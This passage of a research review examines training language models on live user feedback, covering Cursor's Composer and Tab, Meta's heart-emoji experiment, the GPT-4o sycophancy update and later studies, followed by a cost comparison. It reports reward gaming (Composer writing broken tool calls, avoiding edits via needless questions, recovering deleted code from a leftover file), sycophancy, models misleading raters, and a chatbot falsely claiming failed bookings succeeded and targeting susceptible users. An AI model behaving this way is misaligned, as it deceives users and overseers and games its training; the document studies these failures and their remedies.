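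A filter can raise a tool's accept rate while reducing the share of code that the tool completes, as happened in a live test described in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026). Jain doesn't report how much code users accepted from the new Tab model, and gives no sample size or margin of error.

### Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. It reads files, runs commands and edits code at the user's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had begun to train it on users' responses:

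1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It updates the model's parameters.
4. It tests the new version to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. One of the tests is CursorBench, a set of tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the typical task needs changes to 181 lines of code but has a description of only 390 characters, so the model has to work out much of what the engineer wanted.

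Composer's live training adds to a much larger programme of training on simulated coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues say that the computer is far easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that live training avoids the need to simulate that person. Composer's live training is also closer to interactive supervision than Tab's, because users reply to Composer and ask for changes.

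They report results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions of a product:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. If users had sent a dissatisfied message after 10% of replies, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the figure to 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the margins of error or how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. The shorter wait may also have reduced complaints, even if the code was no better.

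Experiments at Microsoft show how much such measures depend on things other than the quality of the code. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a test in which the model stayed the same and only the editor changed, so that a suggestion the user had ignored wouldn't reappear in another form. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in acceptances. Two further experiments compared a new model with the system it was meant to replace, first by itself and then with several changes to the editor:

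| Measure, per user | New model only | New model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% | −10.1% |
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% | +4.4% |
| Accepted characters still there after five minutes | −11.6% | −2.4% |

Neither change in acceptances was statistically significant. The fall in dismissals was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 12 measures. Microsoft trained this model with a language model as the judge, so it isn't an example of learning from live users. But the researchers reported margins of error, which Cursor didn't do in its posts.

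### How Composer gamed its reward

A model games its reward when it learns to score well without doing what the developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing instructions in a fixed format, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with broken tool calls. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. In the policy gradient formula, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success gets a reward of 1, failure gets −1 and Composer would succeed at a hard task 20% of the time. A real attempt would then get −0.6 on average, which is worse than the zero for a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor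 discovered the problem.

In the other case, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so when it asked a question instead, there was no code to penalise. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and Composer began to edit much less often. Cursor noticed this by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

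Tab's reward is also zero when it makes no suggestion. This causes less trouble than in Composer because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion and can keep typing. After a broken tool call or a needless question, a Composer user still hasn't got what they asked for.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step between recording a user's response and calculating the reward may contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and are "less forgiving". They say each attempt to game the reward therefore alerts developers to a flaw in the training system.

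This holds only if users notice the fault and the reward reflects their reaction. In both Composer cases, users could probably see that their task wasn't done. The reward didn't reflect this properly, because Cursor discarded the broken calls in one case and gave no penalty for avoiding an edit in the other. Engineers had to correct both problems, and they found at least the second by monitoring the model.

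Developers have also caught models cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover file from which it could recover part of the deleted code, and Cursor discovered this with monitoring tools. Live users may provide extra clues to cheating, but somebody still has to look for the pattern.

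Users can't report a fault they don't notice. If they kept 80% of Composer's secure edits and 85% of simpler edits that contain a hidden security hole, a reward for edits that stay in the code would favour the insecure ones. Regression tests would catch the security hole only if someone had thought to test for it.

#### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Users may also respond positively to the faulty behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot on the heart emoji that users add to about 0.1% of replies. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the hearts had in training, each on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

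| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye after every message. Han and colleagues discovered this by reading replies. The problem wasn't visible in the rate of hearts, which made the chatbot appear to be improving. The extra hearts may have come mostly from its warmer tone.

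The reward model had looked trustworthy before it was used for training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. Over-optimisation can therefore begin when developers train a model to maximise a measure, even if that measure had predicted users' behaviour very well. OpenAI's GPT-4o incident, discussed with the evidence on misleading approval, was a more serious case of the same problem.

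The 28% rise has a reported margin of error of about nine percentage points. That is probably too small, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many. With a corrected margin, the range for the 28% rise would probably still be above zero, but the range for the 9.7% rise might not be, since its reported range starts at 0.7%.

### Other attempts to learn from users

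Meta had already tried to learn from the public in 2022, when it released BlenderBot 3, the chatbot trained partly on crowdworkers' corrections. Han and colleagues cite its successor, BlenderBot 3x, as a precedent for their work because its training used feedback from users and optional written criticism. Meta collected the feedback with one version and used it to train the next, a much slower cycle than Cursor's.

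Tencent instead used the code that programmers finally left in the file. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's completion tool records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks what the programmer writes between them. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the code written there becomes the training target. A language model shortens it to the length of a useful suggestion, and further checks remove faulty examples. Unlike a rejected Tab suggestion, which shows only that the programmer didn't want it, this method also captures what they wrote instead, much as the expert in DAgger supplies the right action after a mistake.

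Over five months, the accept rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of code written by the tool rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which is another sign that the accept rate can overstate how much more useful a tool has become. Engineers also revised the method throughout this period, and the monthly figures don't include a control group that kept the old model.

Echo emphasises continuous learning, but its main training used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, so it is offline by the definitions used here. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer's final code may be only a quick workaround. It may also contain a bad suggestion that the programmer accepted without checking, in which case the model is trained on its own mistake as if it were the right answer.

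*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system that can train an agent on a user's replies while the user keeps working with it. A separate model reads each reply, scores the agent's previous message and turns any correction into a hint. The agent trains on these scores and hints after every 16 examples. In the test, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who shared one agent. The agent learned their preferences in about 10 sessions, compared with 14.5 for a method that stores notes about users without changing the model's parameters. When each user had a separate agent, the advantage disappeared (15.0 sessions compared with 15.1).

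These preferences were also very simple. For example, the student disliked bold text and numbered lists, and the teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens of feedback. The experiment shows that the system can learn from replies in real time, but not that it would cope with users who are vague or change their minds.

Some products may be able to store notes instead of retraining the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that every change to a model's parameters requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and describes an agent that keeps its parameters fixed and learns by adding to an external memory. The agent's success rate was 1.6 times that of a version without this learning when it received only a right-or-wrong verdict after each task, and 2.6 times that of the same version when it received corrections.

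### What company reports cannot show

Only Cursor has the user interactions, the full reward formulas and the models behind its results, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. It also has a commercial reason to publish its successes. Its posts are more credible because they report the two Composer failures, but readers can't tell how many other failures there were or how many updates brought no improvement.

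The posts also don't show that online feedback caused the gains. The Tab figures compare the new model with its predecessor, and the Composer test doesn't include a model trained offline on the same amount of user data. Either product might have improved about as much with one large batch of stored reactions. Jin and colleagues expected an online loop to bring "major gains" over the fixed logs they used, but they didn't test this. A company could test it by training one copy of a model in a live loop for a month and another on the same number of interactions collected from users of the starting version, then randomly assigning users to the two.

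It is also unclear how much real-time training contributes to Cursor's newer models. In its announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor credits harder simulated tasks and written hints inserted where the model went wrong, and doesn't mention real-time training.

All these measures are short-term. Most Composer users respond within an hour of an edit, and Microsoft counted accepted code after 30 seconds and five minutes. Code with a bug that appears a month later would count as a success by both measures. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but they don't report whether training on hearts made anyone stay longer.

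Faster updates make this harder to fix. Cursor wants short cycles so that its data come from the current policy, but a version replaced after five hours can't go through the week-long tests that Microsoft typically ran. Cursor could keep some users on an older version for months and compare them with everyone else. This would measure the effect of the loop as a whole, even if it couldn't identify which update caused a problem. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will take on longer tasks, and that users will respond less often but judge complete results when they do. Those judgements should be more reliable, but Cursor would have to wait longer for them.

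## Evidence that human approval can mislead training

Only the users in Meta's test encountered the chatbot that said goodbye too often. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update with a more serious fault of the same kind to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated GPT-4o model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users who would be better served by a correction.

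### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose a tenant tells the chatbot that they will stop paying rent until the landlord fixes the boiler. A cautious reply warns that the landlord could evict them, and a flattering one praises their courage. The main reward scores the cautious reply one point higher, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one two points higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the cautious reply gets the higher combined score only if w is below one third. At 30% it leads by 0.1 points, and at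 40% it trails by 0.2. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply training favors, even if the main reward is as good as before. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used.

The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the release process did not test for. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

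OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed its system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests, to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some updates on volunteers first. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

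Neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs reward, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without it. In the earlier account, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, while in the later one it says this update introduced an additional reward based on them. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

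### Agreement in stored comparisons

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether comparisons by paid raters share the problem found with user clicks. It used 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's stored comparisons. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model fitted to predict the rater's choice from these labels was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

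All else equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so when the user is wrong, their preference for agreement conflicts with their preference for truth.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a convincing sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the bias, because the correction gave no details and the sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Five people also judged each pair without internet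 access. They mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them held the misconception, so users judging replies about their own beliefs might do worse.

A later audit separates agreement that the user deserves from agreement that they don't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly replies agreed with users' claims in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The table compares the reply that people preferred with the one they rejected:

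| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this preference is harmless. When users made correct factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When they made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The earlier finding about HH-RLHF therefore holds up, but not all human raters prefer unwarranted agreement. Their preference depends on who they are, what they are asked about and what instructions they receive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, and a reward model could still learn from deserved agreement to favor agreement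 in general.

#### How training can enlarge a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training makes a policy agree more often with false beliefs. The exact solution to the RLHF problem weights each answer by e^(score/β), so agreement becomes more common if the average weight is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections. A few very high scores can dominate this average.

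Suppose a tenant wrongly claims that the law requires a repair within 24 hours, and the starting policy agrees 20% of the time. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is so charming that it scores 3. Corrections score better on average, by 1 to 0.3, yet the best policy changes with β as follows:

| Policy | Answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
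| Starting policy | 20% |
| β = 2 | 17% |
| β = 1 | 21% |
| β = 0.5 | 58% |

With the same reward model, gentle optimisation makes the policy more honest, but stronger optimisation makes it much less honest. Developers who compared only average scores would miss the problem. The effect almost disappears if the starting policy nearly always corrects the claim, because optimisation then has few agreeing answers to make more likely. Shapira and colleagues often found reward models that favoured agreement, and this bias changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

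### Raters who accept more wrong answers

A policy can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people made in a pilot study.

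People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
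|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct than before, if at all. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the raters earned more for correct verdicts. They used the full three minutes for both sets of story answers and spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds versus 540). The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed harder ones.

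#### A critique of the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to under 500 before passing them to the policy. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to identify a correct answer, so training could improve little except how persuasive the answers sounded.

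Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference. They didn't rerun the other two experiments, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

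They didn't repeat the human study either. That study remains good evidence that people under time pressure accept more wrong answers from a model trained to persuade a poorly informed judge. The original paper's first author defended the limited information as realistic, and some real judges know too little to check an answer. But ordinary RLHF usually gives the policy the text it needs, so the 18- to 24-point increases are a poor guide to how much damage ordinary RLHF does.

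### Learning which users to mislead

The policies in that study had no information about the people who would judge them, but a chatbot often has a lot of information about its user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how a chatbot might use such information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO in repeated rounds, using language models to play the users and rate the replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

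In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users discussed problems such as substance abuse and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging what they already wanted to do. The original model almost always gave safe advice, but after a few rounds of training it encouraged these users instead.

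Williams and colleagues then made only some users in this second scenario susceptible; the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while treating the others properly.

Suppose 1,000 people use such a chatbot and 20 are susceptible. If it gives everyone good advice, 980 approve, but if it encourages everyone, only the 20 do. It can please all 1,000 only by telling the two groups apart. Approval would then rise from 98% to 100%, and a company running an A/B test would record an improvement.

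The researchers designed these users, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. Many of the background descriptions also implied that the susceptible users were gullible. This made them easier to recognise, but the chatbot still learned to target them without this clue. Training on simulated ratings made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behave harmfully too. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the lead researchers on this experiment, think user feedback differs in important ways from paid raters' feedback, and they cite real products that user feedback has made worse.

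#### Newer models

Sycophancy remains common in more recent models, but the rate varies widely. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which users simply stated that they believed a wrong answer. Models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement. Without information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Another person's profile made little difference, and the effect of the user's own profile shrank when a long conversation separated it from the message.

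Nearly all the models agreed noticeably more readily when they had information about the user, and a reward based on that user's approval could strengthen this tendency. But the profiles were artificial and the experiment didn't train models on ratings, so it isn't evidence that these models have learned to target susceptible people. The newest models tested were from the GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 generation, and later ones may behave differently. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally has this effect.

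### How exposed each channel is

Online, offline and interactive feedback can all reward a pleasing mistake, because people judge by what they see and what they like. The three differ in how much the model can learn about the person judging it and in who is likely to notice the mistake.

Stored comparisons give the model the least opportunity to influence raters, who have already made their choices. Developers can also inspect the comparisons years later, as in the 2026 audit of those Anthropic published in 2022. They can then remove or reweight examples that reward unwarranted agreement. If nobody inspects the data, the same bias passes into every model trained on it.

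Live feedback corrects faults that users dislike, such as Composer's needless questions, which left users without the code they had asked for. GPT-4o's flattery, however, pleased many of the people it harmed, so each further round of training on their approval would have made the model more flattering. Online contact with users still helped OpenAI recognise the problem within two days, by watching early use and feedback. The correction came from staff who interpreted users' reactions, whereas the automatic reward had encouraged the flattery. Clicks also come only from users who choose to respond, and Williams and colleagues note that some people may deliberately give misleading ratings to encourage harmful behaviour.

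Dialogue gives a model the most opportunity to influence the person rating it. When a rater compares two finished answers, the policy usually has no information about that rater, so training rewards only tricks that work on the average rater. In a conversation, the model can pick up information about the user and change what they want before they rate it, as the booking assistant did. Paid raters who chat with the model before choosing a reply, as Anthropic's did, are open to the same influence.

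In conversation, people can also object to an answer, and the model may give in even when it was right. Sharma and colleagues had users reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. A developer who later trained on such conversations could label a correct answer as an error because the user objected and the model apologized.

### Remedies and how well they work

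The tenant who stopped paying rent might give a thumbs-up today and regret it when the eviction letter arrives. Asking again after a month would catch this, and OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction follows the same idea. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight, which would avoid the wait but make the reward depend on how realistic the simulation is. A delay doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate people, and a model rewarded for later approval has more time to do so. When Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps of conversation, they found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but the training was too unstable for the result to be conclusive.

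One remedy is to have someone other than the user rate the responses, since an independent rater has no reason to favour praise for the user's opinions. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining several people's judgements, which should help with individual lapses but not with mistakes that most non-experts make. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a second judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking scenario, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which the judge was worse at recognising.

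A second judge can also share the bias it is supposed to correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Those for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers picked 20 values likely to cause problems and trained a small Llama model on each, once with instructions that favoured the value and once with instructions that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites. The difference was small but went in the same direction for all 20 values, whereas for 20 values chosen at random it went in both directions.

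A second training signal can help if it has enough weight and covers the right fault. OpenAI's main reward, for example, limited sycophancy until other changes weakened that reward. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety data into their training, but even when it made up 75% of the data, the chatbot still encouraged many susceptible users. The safety examples didn't cover that situation well enough to outweigh those users' ratings.

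Shapira and colleagues derive a more targeted option, an agreement penalty. It lowers the scores of answers that agree with a false belief by just enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than in the starting policy. In the example with the 24-hour repair, a penalty of 0.86 would keep agreement at 20% when β is 0.5. To apply it, developers must already know that the tenant's claim is false, and they often want human feedback to establish whether such claims are true.

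Adding a request for truthful answers to a reward model's input can also help. When Sharma and colleagues did this with Claude 2's reward model, it picked less sycophantic replies. Without the request, when choosing from 4,096 replies about the hardest misconceptions, the model picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

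**Testing before release.** OpenAI's new sycophancy tests fill an obvious gap, but general tests can miss a model that misbehaves with only a few people. The chatbot trained with a user group in which 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data improved scores on such tests, but the harmful behaviour remained. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training. Tests that vary the user's profile, like those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, could also reveal differences in treatment that don't show up in an average.

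Hands-on testing came closest to catching the GPT-4o fault, which supports OpenAI's promise to let testers' doubts block a release. Such testing is less reliable for mistakes that look right. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers themselves can be fooled in the same way as the raters.

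## What each channel costs

Asking users again after a month, paying independent raters and giving testers more time all make feedback more expensive. The table divides the cost of each channel into five parts. Online feedback has two columns because a developer's costs differ between paid raters and product users.

| | Online, paid raters | Online, product users | Offline | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
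| Human time per judgement | Seconds to minutes, paid | Little, unpaid | Paid once, then reused | Minutes per exchange, often unpaid |
| Generating outputs | New ones every round | Already part of the service | Once | Several drafts per task |
| Training compute | High | High | Low | Low from logs, higher if live |
| Waiting before an update | Every round | Hours | None after collection | At least until the exchange ends |
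| Risk to users | Low until release | Each new version reaches them | Low until release | They read the bad drafts |

Labour and computing have market prices, but developers have to estimate what delay and risk cost them.

### The price of a judgement

Pay depends mostly on expertise. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business article from Dagens PS, reports that the average AI trainer earns $31 an hour. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25, while licensed experts in medicine, law and finance get $75 to $200. These figures come from Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers and has a reason to make the work look attractive. Mercor gives its own average as $111. Some data labellers say they earned as little as €3 an hour.

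PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites a Bloomberg report that civil rights attorneys were offered up to $400 an hour and software engineers $120. General labelling pays far less, and rates can fall. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that when a Meta project paying $21 an hour ended early, Mercor offered the workers similar work at $16.

The price of a judgement also depends on how long it takes. At $31 an hour, a ten-second comparison costs about 9 cents and a five-minute one $2.58, so clients can save money by allowing less time. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a worker whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Workers who ran over then lost their pay for that task. Rushed raters are probably also easier to mislead.

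Several projects give a price per label:

- **Simple labels.** In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid people $0.083 per TikTok comment to label hate speech. This included a platform fee that added a third to the workers' pay. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.
- **Preference pairs at Skywork.** Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, estimate that each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay, so a commercial project might pay more.
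- **Preference pairs from crowdworkers.** Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 to $1.55. They divided the cost of a 2022 Anthropic project, at least $60,000, by the number of examples it collected. The figure covers only labour and is a rough guide to current prices.

Experts often do more than compare answers. In one project described in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, workers wrote a question, an ideal answer and detailed grading criteria. Each task took several hours, and three hours at Mercor's average pay would cost $333.

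Interactive judgements also take longer than a click. The tenant spent three minutes on two failed boiler notes. That time would be worth $1.55 at the average AI trainer's pay, although the developer doesn't pay for it.

### Generating outputs and training on them

New outputs from a small model cost almost nothing compared with human labels. Banerjee and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to write about 106,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate replies, for $15.56 at commercial rates. Having a larger model judge every pair 32 times cost $1,053. Larger policies and long tasks, such as the research tasks discussed earlier, cost more to run.

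Offline training is cheap too. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor (GPU) that rented for $1.75 an hour, or less than $0.0002 per example. The paper gives a lower figure, $0.00001, which doesn't match its own numbers.

Online training needs much more computing because the policy has to keep writing answers. Li (2026) measured the difference in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* by running eight training methods in the same software on Qwen 2.5 models and testing them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The online method was a version of GRPO that wrote four answers to each problem. The offline methods included supervised fine-tuning, which imitates correct answers, and the preference methods IPO and DPO. The costs below use Li's price of about $3 per GPU-hour.

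| Model and method | Accuracy | Training time | GPUs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, IPO | 34.5% | 4 min | 1 | $0.20 |
| 0.5 billion, online | 32.5% | 183 min | 2 | $18.30 |
| 1.5 billion, fine-tuning | 54.4% | 14 min | 1 | $0.70 |
| 1.5 billion, DPO | 49.1% | 20 min | 1 | $1.00 |
| 1.5 billion, online | 58.0% | 84 min | 2 | $8.40 |

For the smaller model, Li reports that the online method cost 46 times as much as the offline ones and didn't beat the best of them. That figure matches the ratio of training times, but the online run also used twice as many GPUs, so it took about 90 times as many GPU-hours. The two-point gap in accuracy could be due to chance, since the test had only 1,319 problems. For the larger model, the online method did best, but it took six times as long to train as fine-tuning and used 12 times as many GPU-hours.

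Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems during training to learn from its own successes. However, the online method's lead over fine-tuning disappeared on harder maths problems, where it scored 26.6% and fine-tuning scored 27.0%. Li didn't run the online method on models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the lead would grow with model size.

All of these runs used maths answers that a program could check, so nobody paid or waited for human labels, and the study provides evidence only about computing costs. Even a ratio of 90 meant spending about $18 more, which would buy about 14 preference pairs at $1.30 each.

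### Waiting and risk

Whether online feedback causes delay depends on how many raters are available. Fewer than 20 people labelled data for Skywork, at a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that rate, 200,000 pairs would take 67 to 100 weeks and 20,000 would take seven to ten, so a method that needs only the smaller number could save a small team more than a year.

With a large workforce, however, online training would take longer than offline training, because each round has to wait for the previous update. The Meta project employed about 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to Futurism. If each judged 40 stored pairs at five minutes a pair, they would finish 200,000 pairs in under four hours. OpenAI moved to batches partly because continuous collection left too little time to check labels. Cursor's cycles take only hours, but its users are already at work when each new version arrives.

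Those users also bear the risk of a bad update. Suppose one of Cursor Tab's updates made 1% of responses harmful. With at least 25 million requests between updates, users would receive at least 250,000 harmful responses before the next version. Paid raters checking the update before release might read a few dozen harmful responses. Offline training doesn't expose users to this risk until the model is released.

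### A break-even example

Suppose human raters allowed the same saving that Asghari and colleagues found with simulated ones: 20,000 labels online, in about 313 rounds, instead of 200,000 offline. That saves 180,000 labels. The other numbers in the example are:

- **Time (assumed):** each round takes an hour in a 40-hour week, so the online run takes about eight weeks.
- **Computing (partly assumed):** the developers reserve eight GPUs for all eight weeks. At Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, this costs $32,256. An offline run needs 20 GPU-hours, or $60.
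- **Staff (assumed):** one extra engineer works on the online run for eight weeks at $100 an hour, which costs $32,000.

The online run therefore costs an extra $64,196 before counting any delay. It saves money if

180,000 × price per label > $64,196

which means a price above about $0.36. The last column assumes that each week of delay costs the company $20,000. The expert price is also partly assumed: a 15-minute judgement at Mercor's average pay.

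| Price per label | Saved on labels | Left after computing and staff | Delay it can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.083 | $14,940 | −$49,256 | None |
| $0.10 | $18,000 | −$46,196 | None |
| $0.70 | $126,000 | $61,804 | 3.1 weeks |
| $1.30 | $234,000 | $169,804 | 8.5 weeks |
| $27.75 (expert) | $4,995,000 | $4,930,804 | 247 weeks |

Online collection would lose money at Skywork's lowest price and save money at its highest, since the break-even price lies between them. If a large workforce could supply the offline labels almost at once, the online run would delay release by the full eight weeks, and the break-even price would rise to about $1.25.

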